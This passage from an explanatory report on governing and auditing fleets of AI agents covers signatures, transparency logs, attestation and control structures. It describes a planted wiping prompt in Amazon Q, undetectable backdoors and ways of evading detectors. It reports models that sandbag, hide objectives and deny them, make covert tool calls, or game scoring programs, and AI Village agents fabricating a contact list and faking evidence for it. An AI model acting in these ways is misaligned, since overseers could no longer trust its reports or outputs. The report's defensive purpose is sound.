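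To require three shares, the owner adds a random multiple of x², which turns the line into a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems use a prime far larger than 13, so nobody can guess the secret by trying every value.

The chain would encrypt the backup with a short key, put a full encrypted copy at each of the five sites and split only the key, because each share is as large as the secret being split. A thief at one site would get an unreadable file and one share, which is useless alone. The backup should still leave out the supplier keys, so that a thief who collects three shares can read the prompts but not place orders.

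An intruder can make an encrypted backup useless by destroying the key. NCSC suggests keeping a copy of the master key on paper in a safe. With secret sharing, the paper could hold one share instead of the whole key, so a burglar who opened the safe could not recover the key from that share alone.

A damaged or false share is harder to detect. If site 2 returns 5 instead of 4, the calculation gives the wrong secret, 6, with no sign of an error. If the secret is the key to an encrypted backup, staff would notice because the wrong key would not open the file. They could then try other combinations of shares until one worked.

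The percentages also assume that the sites fail independently. If one administrator's login opens all five sites and has a 0.5% chance of being stolen, theft of the key becomes about 500 times as likely as the table suggests for three of five shares. The chain might therefore place its shares with two cloud companies, its bank, its law firm and its head office, with different people in charge of each. Rebuilding the key also puts it all in one place again, so staff should do that on a clean machine with no network connection, and encrypt the backups with a new key after every rehearsal.

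## Independent audit of stored agent code

If an intruder's line stays in the shared prompt for 45 days, it costs the shop chain $9 million. An auditor who compared the running prompt with the approved one every day would find the line within a day, when it had cost about $200,000. But the auditor would miss the line if two key holders had signed it by mistake, because the approved prompt would contain it too.

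An audit of agents therefore has to answer three separate questions.

| Question | Evidence | What can still be wrong after a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do the agents run what the company approved? | Hashes, signatures, public logs, attestation | The company approved something harmful |
| Is the approved version safe? | Reading, scanning and testing | The harm has a trigger that nobody tested |
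| Who changed it? | Signed records of every change | Somebody stole the signer's key |

Auditors can determine mathematically whether two files are identical, but nobody has a comparable method for showing that a prompt or a model is safe. A certificate that only describes an agent as "audited" is therefore not very informative.

### What makes an auditor independent

If an auditor asks head office for a copy of the prompt, an intruder or a dishonest executive could send a clean version while the agents run another. The auditor therefore needs direct access to the agent store, and should also collect evidence from the shops. The program that compares prompts should come from somewhere other than the controller, because anyone who has taken over the controller could make that program report a match every time.

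Pay can also affect what auditors report. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a field experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the old rules often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Those under the new rules reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much pay alone mattered.

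At the shop chain, the board could hire the auditor for a fixed term, at a fee the chief executive cannot cut. The auditor also needs the power to publish its findings, because the chief executive could ignore a report that no one else receives. A reasonable contract might let the company delay publication for 30 days while it repairs a weakness, but not block publication.

### Hashes, signatures and public logs

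A file's fingerprint is called a hash. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte hash. The key holders sign this hash to approve the file.

Even with signatures, dishonest key holders could sign a special prompt for ten shops and show the auditor only the ordinary one. An append-only transparency log makes this detectable. The company can add entries to this public list, but outsiders can tell if it changes or removes one. If the program that launches each agent rejects any version missing from the log, the key holders can't use their special prompt without leaving evidence of it in the log, where the auditor will look.

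Websites already depend on such logs. A certificate is a file that proves to a browser that it has reached the real site. Since 2018, Google's Chrome has rejected new certificates that are missing from public logs. Site owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

Most transparency logs use a Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle devised in 1979. The shop chain would first hash each of its 10,000 agent records. It would then join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, leaving 5,000. Repeating this gives 2,500, then 1,250, and after 14 rounds a single hash called the root. (A hash without a partner moves up to the next round.) Changing any record changes the root, so publishing the 32-byte root commits the chain to all 10,000 records.

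The tree also lets the chain prove that one record is included without revealing the others. With eight shops, an auditor who has shop 6's record would need three more hashes to check that it is included.

| The auditor has | The chain supplies | The auditor computes |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of shop 6 | Hash of shop 5 | Hash of shops 5–6 |
| Hash of shops 5–6 | Hash of shops 7–8 | Hash of shops 5–8 |
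| Hash of shops 5–8 | Hash of shops 1–4 | Root |

If the result equals the published root, shop 6's record was in the tree. The chain cannot invent hashes that lead to the right root, because that would require finding two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, which nobody has done.

Each doubling of the number of shops adds one hash to the proof. Fourteen hashes are enough for 2¹⁴ = 16,384 records, so a chain with 10,000 agents needs at most 14. Those 14 hashes take up 448 bytes, while the full list of hashes would take up 320,000 bytes. A proof of similar size can show that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

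The chain could still cheat by giving the auditor one root and the shops another. The shops' software should therefore accept a root only if an outside organisation, often called a witness, has also signed it.

### Checking a sample or checking everything

Auditors often examine a sample, which works poorly when only a few agents have been altered. Suppose an intruder alters 10 of 10,000 agents, and an auditor checks 300 at random. The chance that the sample misses all ten is close to 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, so the audit finds an altered agent only about 26% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the auditor would have to check about 2,600 agents. If the intruder altered only one agent, the auditor would have to check 9,500.

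An auditor who repeats the audit every day with a fresh sample of 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten altered agents within ten days, provided they stay altered. In the meantime, those agents can cost the chain $80,000 a day if they spend up to their limits. The auditor must also keep the sample secret, because an intruder who knew which shops were next could restore their clean prompts just before the audit.

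An auditor can check every stored record by comparing hashes, so sampling is unnecessary. The whole fleet's data fits in 10 gigabytes, which an ordinary computer can hash in about a minute, and the auditor can then compare all 10,000 results with the log. Sampling makes more sense when each check takes human effort, such as reading an agent's notes or testing how it handles a difficult order.

### From the published text to the running agent

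After the unauthorised edit to Grok in May 2025, xAI said it would publish the chatbot's system prompts on GitHub. Anyone can read them there, so colleagues or journalists may notice a bad line. But readers cannot tell whether xAI's servers load the published text, add to it, or run a version that has since been changed. Adding the hash of each prompt to a transparency log would prove when xAI published it, but not that Grok was using it.

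Outsiders can test for large differences by giving the published prompt to the same model and comparing its answers with Grok's. They would probably miss a small bias on a rare topic. Asking the chatbot to recite its prompt is no better, because the prompt could instruct it to recite something else.

Programmers write the harness as source code, which a compiler turns into the file that the shops run. An auditor who reads the source also needs to check that this file came from that source. A reproducible build makes this possible because the same source always produces exactly the same file. The auditor can compile the source independently and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the shops' file. Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons, such as a date stamped into the file.

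The other link is attestation, which is signed evidence, usually from hardware, of which software a machine is running. When the machine starts, it hashes each program before running it and stores the hashes in a protected chip. The auditor sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes, so the auditor can tell that the reply is not an old one. The auditor then looks up the hashes in the log.

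Apple combines these methods in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. It lists the servers' software in a transparency log, and a phone sends a request only to a server that attests to running a listed version.

Attestation would cover the shop chain's prompt only if the harness also hashed the prompt and included the hash. Like signatures, it wouldn't cover web pages or the agent's memory. The auditor also has to trust the chip, and researchers have extracted signing keys from such hardware several times. On a hosted service, the chain can use attestation only if the provider offers it.

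These checks help establish conditions that designs for controlling agents often assume. Goujon, for example, guarantees that every permitted action carries a verified authorisation, but only if the keys are intact, a working checkpoint covers every route, and the action carried out is identical to the one verified.

### Why scanners miss harmful instructions

In July 2025, Amazon released a version of Amazon Q, its coding assistant extension for the Visual Studio Code editor, that contained a prompt planted by an intruder. The prompt told an AI agent to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) dates the planting to 13 July and the release to 17 July.

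AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token in the build system had more permissions than it needed. An intruder used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public code, and the next release, 1.84.0, automatically included it. A syntax error stopped the malicious code from running. Amazon withdrew the version and told customers to remove every copy.

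An auditor who only compared customers' files with Amazon's release would have found nothing wrong, because the files were identical. The harmful code was also released despite having been public for four days. AWS later published the SHA-256 hash of version 1.84.0, which let customers identify the bad file, but a hash doesn't show whether a file is safe.

Malware scanners look mainly for known files and suspicious patterns in code, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it. The Amazon Q prompt was written in ordinary English, and only its context made it an attack. A developer might give an agent almost the same instruction to clear a test machine.

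*MalSkillBench* (2026) tests scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. Snyk Agent Scan caught 28.7% of the malicious skills, and VirusTotal caught 21.6%. Attacks written entirely in natural language gave scanners less to detect than attacks that eventually ran code. For instance, a static scanner from Cisco caught 77.3% of the skills that downloaded and executed a program.

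The scanners' detection rates are low, but they also raised few false alarms, 82 for Snyk and 4 for VirusTotal. Even with a low false-alarm rate, false alarms can outnumber detected attacks when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 edits to the shop agents were malicious and Snyk's scanner performed equally well on them, it would flag about three of the ten, along with about 205 harmless edits. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) found that another scanner flagged examples in documentation and fake passwords in test files because it matched patterns regardless of the text's purpose.

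Running the text often reveals more than scanning it. An auditor could give the Amazon Q prompt to an agent on an isolated machine full of worthless files and see whether it starts deleting them. For the shop chain, the auditor would run a copy of an agent and keep its orders from being carried out. These tests can reveal the harm only if they include whatever triggers it.

### The compiler problem

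Reading the source code and reproducing the build still leaves the compiler to trust. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in a 1984 lecture called *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker changes a compiler so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. The attacker makes a further change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it adds both changes to that version.
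3. The attacker compiles the compiler once, then deletes both changes from its source code.

Anyone who now reads the source of the login program or the compiler finds nothing wrong, but every new login program still accepts the secret password, and every new compiler passes the trick on to the next. Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code protects people from software they did not write themselves.

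David A. Wheeler published a reply in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 dissertation. In his method, an auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler that should behave as the source describes, although its machine code differs from the suspect compiler's. The auditor then uses the new compiler to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and was originally compiled with itself, the result should match it bit for bit. An attacker could pass this test only by planting a matching trick in the unrelated compiler too.

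Wheeler's test makes Thompson's attack much harder to hide, but it requires readable source code and a repeatable build. A language model's weights have neither, because they are billions of numbers produced by training, and two training runs on the same data rarely produce identical numbers. An auditor therefore has to search the weights directly or question the model.

### A theorem about hidden backdoors

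A backdoored model behaves normally until it receives a particular trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, no practical test can find such a backdoor. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few unimportant digits.

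One version of the backdoor works for any such model. The company adds a check for a valid digital signature hidden in the application's least important digits, and the model reverses its decision if it finds one. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the honest and backdoored models differ, which cryptographers consider infeasible. Seeing some altered applications wouldn't enable the bank to make another. But the backdoor is guaranteed to stay hidden only from auditors who can query the model but can't open its files.

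A stronger version stays hidden even from an auditor who has the complete model and all the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure starts from. To tell the tampered model from a clean one, the auditor would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any efficient program. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, one that uses random Fourier features and one with a single hidden layer, but not for large language models, which have many layers.

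Some defences don't require detecting the backdoor, so the theorem doesn't rule them out. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and require a mathematical proof that the company trained the model correctly, though producing that proof takes far more computing than the training. The bank could also train the model a little further to try to break the backdoor, but the backdoor based on signatures can survive this. Adding random noise to each application may destroy the hidden digits, if the bank knows roughly how large the alterations are.

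The shop chain therefore cannot treat a passed audit as proof that a model from an untrustworthy provider is safe. Such audits could still catch many real attackers, who may be less careful than the attacker in the theorem.

### What auditors can find in models

Anthropic ran an auditing exercise in 2025 on a model it had secretly trained to exploit errors in the programs that score models during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective. The team that failed could only exchange messages with the model, while the other three also had its weights and training data. One failure is not enough to show that access made the difference, but later experiments also suggest that training data is very useful.

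*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute exercise in which the auditors did worse. One team prepared five models, two of which hid their true abilities in tests. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one that was hiding its abilities and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, still slightly worse than chance. Training revealed the hidden abilities, often after a single correct example, but it sometimes improved the honest models too.

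AuditBench allows a broader comparison of auditing tools, using 56 models that were each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests, and to deny it. An AI agent investigates each model and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour is right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best tool in the original study, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to complete.

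Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, reached 59% with a different method. They trained hundreds of models with known habits, then trained one small add-on that makes such models describe their habits. The add-on often produces a truthful description when attached to an unfamiliar model that shares the same base. Shenoy and colleagues put the next best method at 53%, but their lead over the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report is only about one percentage point. On a copy of the model from Anthropic's exercise, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 trained habits but never the objective behind them.

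The results behind these averages vary widely. On the AuditBench models with the most effective training not to confess, auditors averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An attacker would presumably choose that kind of training. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, since the shop chain's auditor would have to investigate all ten.

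Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. An auditor using it without seeing the training data found a hidden motivation 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% using other tools. The translations sometimes contain invented details, so Anthropic tries to confirm them by other means.

Auditors get better results when they know what form the problem takes. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for backdoor triggers. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner first prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then tests pieces of that text for other signs of a trigger, such as unusually predictable answers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports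 that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models tested, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 21%.

The scanner's record is for backdoors with one fixed response. A purchasing agent that slightly prefers one drinks company would probably be harder to catch, because it has no fixed response. The scanner also needs the model's files, which providers of commercial models rarely share.

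*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a test that found part of the trigger in each of 14 small backdoored models without running them. But when an attacker who knew the method confined the backdoor to parts of the model that the test didn't examine properly, and disguised the rest, the test found none of 16 backdoors. In the eight models disguised with random noise, the backdoor still worked every time. A published detection rate may therefore fall sharply once attackers have read about the method.

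Audits can also miss secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour one politician in rare circumstances. Auditors who could only question the models detected nothing unless told which politician the models favoured, and even then the best technique succeeded 17% of the time. Checking the training data worked better. The shop chain already knows which suppliers could benefit from a secret loyalty, so its auditor can give an agent pairs of cases that are identical except for swapped brand names, and look for a preference.

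The auditor should examine the agent's actions as well as its answers. *SilentCall* (2026) describes agents whose weights contain a hidden instruction to use a tool without changing the reply to the user. A shop agent like this could send the price list to a competitor and report a normal order. A record of every tool call, kept outside the agent, would reveal the extra call.

Asking the model directly provides weak evidence. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary model with no hidden objective falsely confessed to something on 4 of 22 questions. Human auditors need help. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), AI assistance raised the share of their attempts that exposed a fault from 4.0% to 14.2%, but 35 of the 71 auditors found nothing with or without it.

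All these experiments on hidden behaviour used models that researchers had altered on purpose, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary greatly with how the researchers altered the models. Accidental faults could be easier to find, because nobody has hidden them, or harder, because they may be spread more widely through the model.

### Finding out who made a change

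Each log entry for the shop chain should contain the hash of the new version, the hash of the one it replaced, and the signatures of the author and approvers. The auditor can then follow any line in the prompt back to the people who signed it. If a team shares one key, the auditor can't tell which member signed, so everyone who can edit an agent needs their own key.

A signature shows which key was used, but not who used it. The public record of changes to Amazon Q identified the intruder only as "lkmanka58". The intruder told 404 Media that a simple request to change the code had been enough to get in, whereas Amazon blamed the token. Both accounts may be true, since such a request could have exposed the token, but the record of changes alone doesn't show how the intruder got in.

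A key holder is often the best person to notice a forged signature. The chain could notify each holder, through a separate system, whenever somebody uses their key. A holder who is notified of an edit they never saw can report it within minutes, while an auditor who reviews the log once a quarter might take months to notice it and would probably have to ask the same holder.

### Secrets, and auditors as targets

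Companies object that audits expose their secrets. The objection is partly valid, because the shops' prompt is useful to fraudsters and every auditor who reads it might leak it.

An auditor can do much of the work without seeing the stored text. Checking whether the agents run the approved version requires only hashes, and no part of the audit requires the supplier keys. Short or predictable records in the chain need extra protection. If a record contained only a spending limit, a stranger could hash every plausible limit and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents this.

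The auditor must read the prompt to judge whether it is safe, but can do so on the chain's premises and take away only notes. Model providers could run the auditor's tests on their own machines, use attestation to prove that they had not altered the tests, and release only the results. The auditor could not then follow up an unexpected finding with a new kind of test, which is a serious loss because few hidden behaviours turn up on the first attempt.

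The other objection is that auditors become targets. A firm that audits 200 retailers has access to the stored agent code of all 200, much as Salesloft held tokens for hundreds of customers. If the firm could also change that code, it could control the retailers' agents. Its access should be read-only, exclude credentials and expire after each audit, and each retailer should keep its own record of what the auditor opened.

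An intruder might also attack the auditor's tools. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret a model's internal activity, can carry a backdoor even if the attacker cannot modify the model. A language model that reads prompts for the auditor is vulnerable to prompt injection, just like an approving agent. An intruder would find it harder to fool two auditors who use different tools.

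An intruder who has taken over the auditor may suppress its warnings. To guard against this, the chain can require the auditor to send a signed statement every day with the latest root of the log and the number of agents checked. If the statement doesn't arrive, staff should treat that as an alarm and compare the hashes themselves.

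## One controller or several

Signatures, backups and audits make a controller safer, but one system still controls all 10,000 shop agents. The chain could instead split control among regions or vendors, or among several controllers that must agree before anything changes. The choice depends on which benefits of central control the chain would keep after splitting it.

### The case for one controller

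The argument for central control is that agents multiply faster than people can supervise them one by one, that urgent fixes and permission withdrawals must reach every agent, and that only an authority over all the agents can make sure they do.

The chain would need about 83 people working eight-hour days just to look at each of its 40,000 daily orders for one minute. According to Reid and colleagues, reviewers with too much to check start to trust the automated output and approve requests by reflex, and they may eventually lose the skills they need to judge that output.

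Microsoft recommends a single registry that lists every agent in an organisation. Administrators can then quarantine an unapproved agent, so that users can't find it and it can't connect to other agents or to company data. Microsoft sells such a registry, and the forecast it cites of 1.3 billion agents by 2028 comes from research it sponsored. Its basic point is still sound, because administrators can't quarantine an agent they don't know about. But a central controller doesn't add reviewers, and ten regional teams could use the same automatic checks.

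A fix has to reach every agent because fraudsters can still exploit any it misses. If the fix for the fraudsters' trick missed 1,000 agents, the chain would still lose about $20,000 a day.

Kang, Yang and Amin (2025), in *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*, add an argument based on consistency. They argue that human oversight works only if software enforces the policies people set, and that nobody can audit the oversight or the enforcement without complete records. They therefore put one control plane above all of an organisation's AI components. However, consistent rules don't have to run on one system. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose a design whose control functions can run in a single process, in several regions, or in local domains that share policies. The paper is a draft with no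 test results, so it shows only that the design is coherent.

### Software that nobody has to update

Agents that nobody manages together are hard even to count, and estimates for OpenClaw, the program for running personal agents, vary widely. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 copies open to the internet on 31 January 2026. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 in the first 24 hours of scanning, with the total still rising. Exposure usually falls after the first scan for a weakness, as owners install fixes, but here new users were arriving too quickly. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that exposure had fallen sharply from its February peak, but that Censys had still confirmed 63,070 live copies on 31 March. *ASTELD* (2026) cites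 a secondhand figure of more than 500,000. Differences in method probably explain much of the variation.

Estimates of how many copies were vulnerable also differ. SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4% as open to attackers running their own code, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* put the vulnerable share at 63%. The lower figure matches the 15,200 vulnerable copies and 42,900 addresses in HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet*, so the higher one may include other weaknesses.

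Many owners had apparently not installed OpenClaw's critical security fixes. The project changed its name twice in January, the second time at about the time it released the fixes. Strobes reports that 78% of the exposed control panels still showed one of the two older names. This evidence is indirect, because the name on a panel doesn't prove which fixes the software has.

The best data on patching concern Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet daily for a year and found 152,137 addresses with an openly reachable Ollama server. For each of five known flaws, only 0.43–2.90% of the addresses with an unfixed version ever upgraded in place. The exposed servers as a group did become safer, but mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones appeared with different versions.

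Those percentages understate how many owners installed a fix. Half the addresses were visible on no more than five days, so many owners could have upgraded without being observed or come back under another address. People who leave a server open to the internet may also be less careful than most owners. Ollama serves models rather than running agents, and Xu and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to other software.

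Even so, the Ollama and OpenClaw figures are good evidence that publishing a fix is not enough, and they support making somebody responsible for installing it. They don't show that one controller would do this better than ten, because most of these owners probably had no controller.

### One organisation or one system

Reid and colleagues give the fullest account of what an organisation loses when it doesn't govern every agent. Within one organisation, managers can shut down an agent and any agents it has started, withdraw a permission mid-task, and restore an earlier state. When several organisations share an environment, each can do these things only to its own agents.

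In one invented example, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating with a supplier's agent. The purchasing agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. If both agents belonged to the company, staff could cancel the order, but because the supplier is a separate organisation, they have to use the marketplace's dispute process.

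Control is weakest on the open internet. If an agent learned to copy itself and rent its own computers, nobody would have the authority to shut down all the copies. There is also no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid, so current systems make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for long-running agents. If a fault spreads through a shared registry of tools, several operators may have to act together to halt it, and it is unclear what legal protection they would have if the halt disrupted someone's business.

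This supports the premise about authority, but the authority belongs to an organisation rather than to a machine. The chain's board could order the teams running ten regional controllers to install a fix, and dismiss a manager who refused. But this would be slower than a command from one controller, and it would depend on all ten teams. If each team had a 5% chance of missing a call at night, at least one would miss it about 40% of the time. One controller is therefore most useful when a fix is needed within minutes.

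### Which powers have to be central

Forethought argues for dividing control on political grounds. It recommends that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and that governments avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks. A company can treat each of a controller's four powers the same way, centralising only those that would work badly if divided.

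| Power | What head office needs | What the regions can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Read | A list of every agent, its owner and its version, plus reports of suspicious orders | The full prompts, the agents' notes and the supplier keys |
| Rewrite | The ability to propose a fix and set a deadline | Approval and release |
| Stop | The ability to pause agents, withdraw permissions and lower limits | The ability to pause the region's own agents |
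| Restore | A list of old versions that nobody should bring back | The backups and the ability to load them |

A central reviewer has to read orders from all the regions, because a fraudster can spread an attack across them. If one shop in each of ten regions overpays the same new supplier, each region will have only one odd order, and only somebody who compares the regions will see a pattern. The reviewer doesn't need the supplier keys to compare them.

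Restoring old instructions is a limited form of rewriting them, so it makes sense to divide the two powers in the same way.

Dividing the power to rewrite can delay an urgent fix in some regions. Suppose nine regions install the fix for the fraudsters' trick immediately and the tenth takes a week. The delay costs about $140,000. Head office could reduce that loss without rewriting anything by lowering the late region's order limit from $2,000 to $400, which would cut the fraudsters' maximum takings to $28,000.

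### Central stopping and regional rewriting

For these reasons, it is probably better to give one controller the power to stop agents and divide the power to rewrite them among several. Agent 365 is already close to this arrangement, since administrators can block agents but apparently can't edit their instructions.

One objection to a central stop is that an intruder could use it to stop every agent, halting $10 million of orders a day, and demand a ransom to let the agents start again.

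A pause is still much less dangerous in an attacker's hands than a new prompt, because everybody notices it and the agents can resume work as soon as it ends. Central control should therefore include pausing but not deletion, since the Stryker intruders did their damage by erasing devices.

The chain can also limit how long an intruder with a stolen key can pause the fleet. Suppose head office can pause the fleet for six hours once a week, and any longer or additional pause needs the consent of six of the ten regions. An intruder who steals head office's key can then delay about $2.5 million of orders, and the chain has a week to replace the key before the intruder can pause the fleet again. In a real emergency, six regions should be able to agree to extend the pause before the six hours run out.

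The opposite problem is an intruder who has taken over one region. If the central stop works by sending a command to the regional controller, the intruder can ignore it. The command should instead go to somebody the intruder doesn't control. For example, the chain could arrange in advance for its suppliers to refuse orders from any account named in a notice signed by head office. Someone holding the signing key could use it to block orders but not to place them.

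With these limits, central stopping seems right for the shops' purchasing agents. For agents that can't safely pause, such as those controlling refrigerators or hospital equipment, the central command should instead switch them to simple, fixed rules.

### Ten regional controllers

Cells divide a fleet under one set of administrators, whereas regional controllers have separate administrators, keys and software. Suppose an intruder has a 0.1% chance of seizing any one controller in a given year. With ten independent controllers, the chance of at least one seizure is

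1 − 0.999¹⁰

or about 1%. A breach becomes about ten times as likely, but it reaches only 1,000 shops. The average number of agents that intruders seize stays at ten a year.

Using several controllers still reduces the average harm if staff have to repair agents by hand, at 50 a day. When 10,000 agents need repair, the time they spend out of action adds up to about 1,005,000 agent-days (one agent-day is one agent out of action for one day), compared with only about 10,500 when 1,000 need repair.

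| | One controller | Ten separate controllers | Ten controllers with a shared update source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any seizure in a year | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Chance of losing the whole fleet | 0.1% | Practically zero | 0.1% |
| Average number of agents seized per year | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Average loss per year, in agent-days | 1,005 | 105 | 1,110 |

The last column assumes that all ten controllers automatically install updates from one source, which an intruder also has a 0.1% chance of seizing. The original risk to the whole fleet comes back and the ten smaller risks remain, so the chain would have been better off with one controller. A shared login system or an outside security program could have the same effect. CrowdStrike's customers all had their own administrators, but the faulty file still crashed their computers on the same morning.

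Smaller controllers may also be easier to break into. A company that can afford 20 security staff could have one strong team or ten teams of two. With the figures above, splitting control is still worthwhile until each regional controller is nearly ten times as easy to seize as the single one. If harm grew only in proportion to the number of agents seized, splitting control would not reduce the average harm, and any weakening of the defences would increase it. The case for regional controllers therefore depends on large failures doing disproportionate harm, whether because of the repair queue or for some other reason.

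### A quorum of controllers

The chain could have several controllers that all manage the whole fleet, instead of giving each controller its own region. An agent would accept a change only if enough of them, a quorum, had signed it. The controllers would also have to agree on which version is the latest, even if one of them sent false information or stopped responding.

Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport showed in 1980 that this kind of agreement needs at least 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f faulty ones. Signed messages reduce that number if every message arrives within a known time. On an ordinary network, where nobody can distinguish a slow controller from a dead one, the minimum is 3f + 1 even with signatures.

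Three controllers are too few to tolerate one faulty one. If the shop chain required all three signatures, one silent controller would block every change, so it accepts two. Suppose the controllers are A, B and C, and an intruder controls C. C signs a statement with A that version 8 is the latest, and another with B that version 9 is. Both statements have two valid signatures, so different shops load different versions.

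With four controllers, the chain can require three signatures and still work if one controller is silent. Any two groups of three have at least two members in common. If only one controller is faulty, at least one of those two is honest, and it won't sign contradictory statements. By the same rule, a chain with ten controllers needs seven signatures and can tolerate three faulty controllers.

If each of four controllers has an independent 0.1% chance of seizure in a year, the chance that an intruder seizes two or more is about

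6 × 0.001² = 0.0006%

or one in about 170,000. That looks far safer than one controller. But if all four run the same software, and an intruder has even a 0.01% chance of finding a flaw in it, that flaw is about 17 times as likely to cause a breach as two separate seizures. Two silent controllers would also be enough to block every change, including an urgent fix.

A quorum helps protect against a controller that malfunctions or sends false information, but people would still need to review the text of each prompt. It works better for rewriting prompts than for stopping agents, because a stop should not have to wait for three signatures.

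### How much different vendors help

If the chain used models from two providers, it would depend less on either. The 19-day withdrawal of Fable 5, for example, would have delayed half as many orders if half the shops had used another provider's model. But the chain would have to test every prompt on both models.

Using different vendors offers less protection against mistakes, because separately built systems often fail on the same problems. John Knight and Nancy Leveson demonstrated this in 1986 with ordinary software. Students at two universities worked from one specification to write 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million test inputs.

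Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. The programmers had worked separately but still made similar mistakes on the difficult parts of the problem.

Using different versions still helped. A majority vote among three versions failed about 19 times less often than a single version did on average. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been several hundredfold, so an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the vote's reliability.

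Different language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), cited by Reid and colleagues, compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time.

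If the chain asked two models to check each invoice and investigated whenever they disagreed, then at the 60% rate it would miss three out of five cases in which both were wrong. The true rate for invoices could be higher or lower, since the leaderboard used multiple-choice questions, which offer only a few ways to be wrong. Kim and colleagues also found that larger and more accurate models, which the chain would naturally want to buy, made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

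Different models can also pass mistakes to one another. In mid-2025, four agents from more than one company were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet looked for it and created an empty file with a matching name, which the other agents took as proof that the list existed. The agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Reid and colleagues conclude that mixing models can reduce the spread of an error but doesn't reliably stop it.

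### Sensible choices that make everyone alike

Even if the chain divided control among ten independent regions, the regions might gradually become alike. In *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011), Nicholas Beale and colleagues described how this happens to banks. A bank makes itself safer by spreading its money over several kinds of investment. If many banks do this in the same way, each is less likely to fail alone, but they become more likely to fail together.

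Suppose each of the chain's ten regions buys demand forecasts from an outside service. Each service has a 1% chance per day of a serious error that disables the region's agents until staff repair them by hand. If the regions all use different services, each region fails on 1% of days, usually alone.

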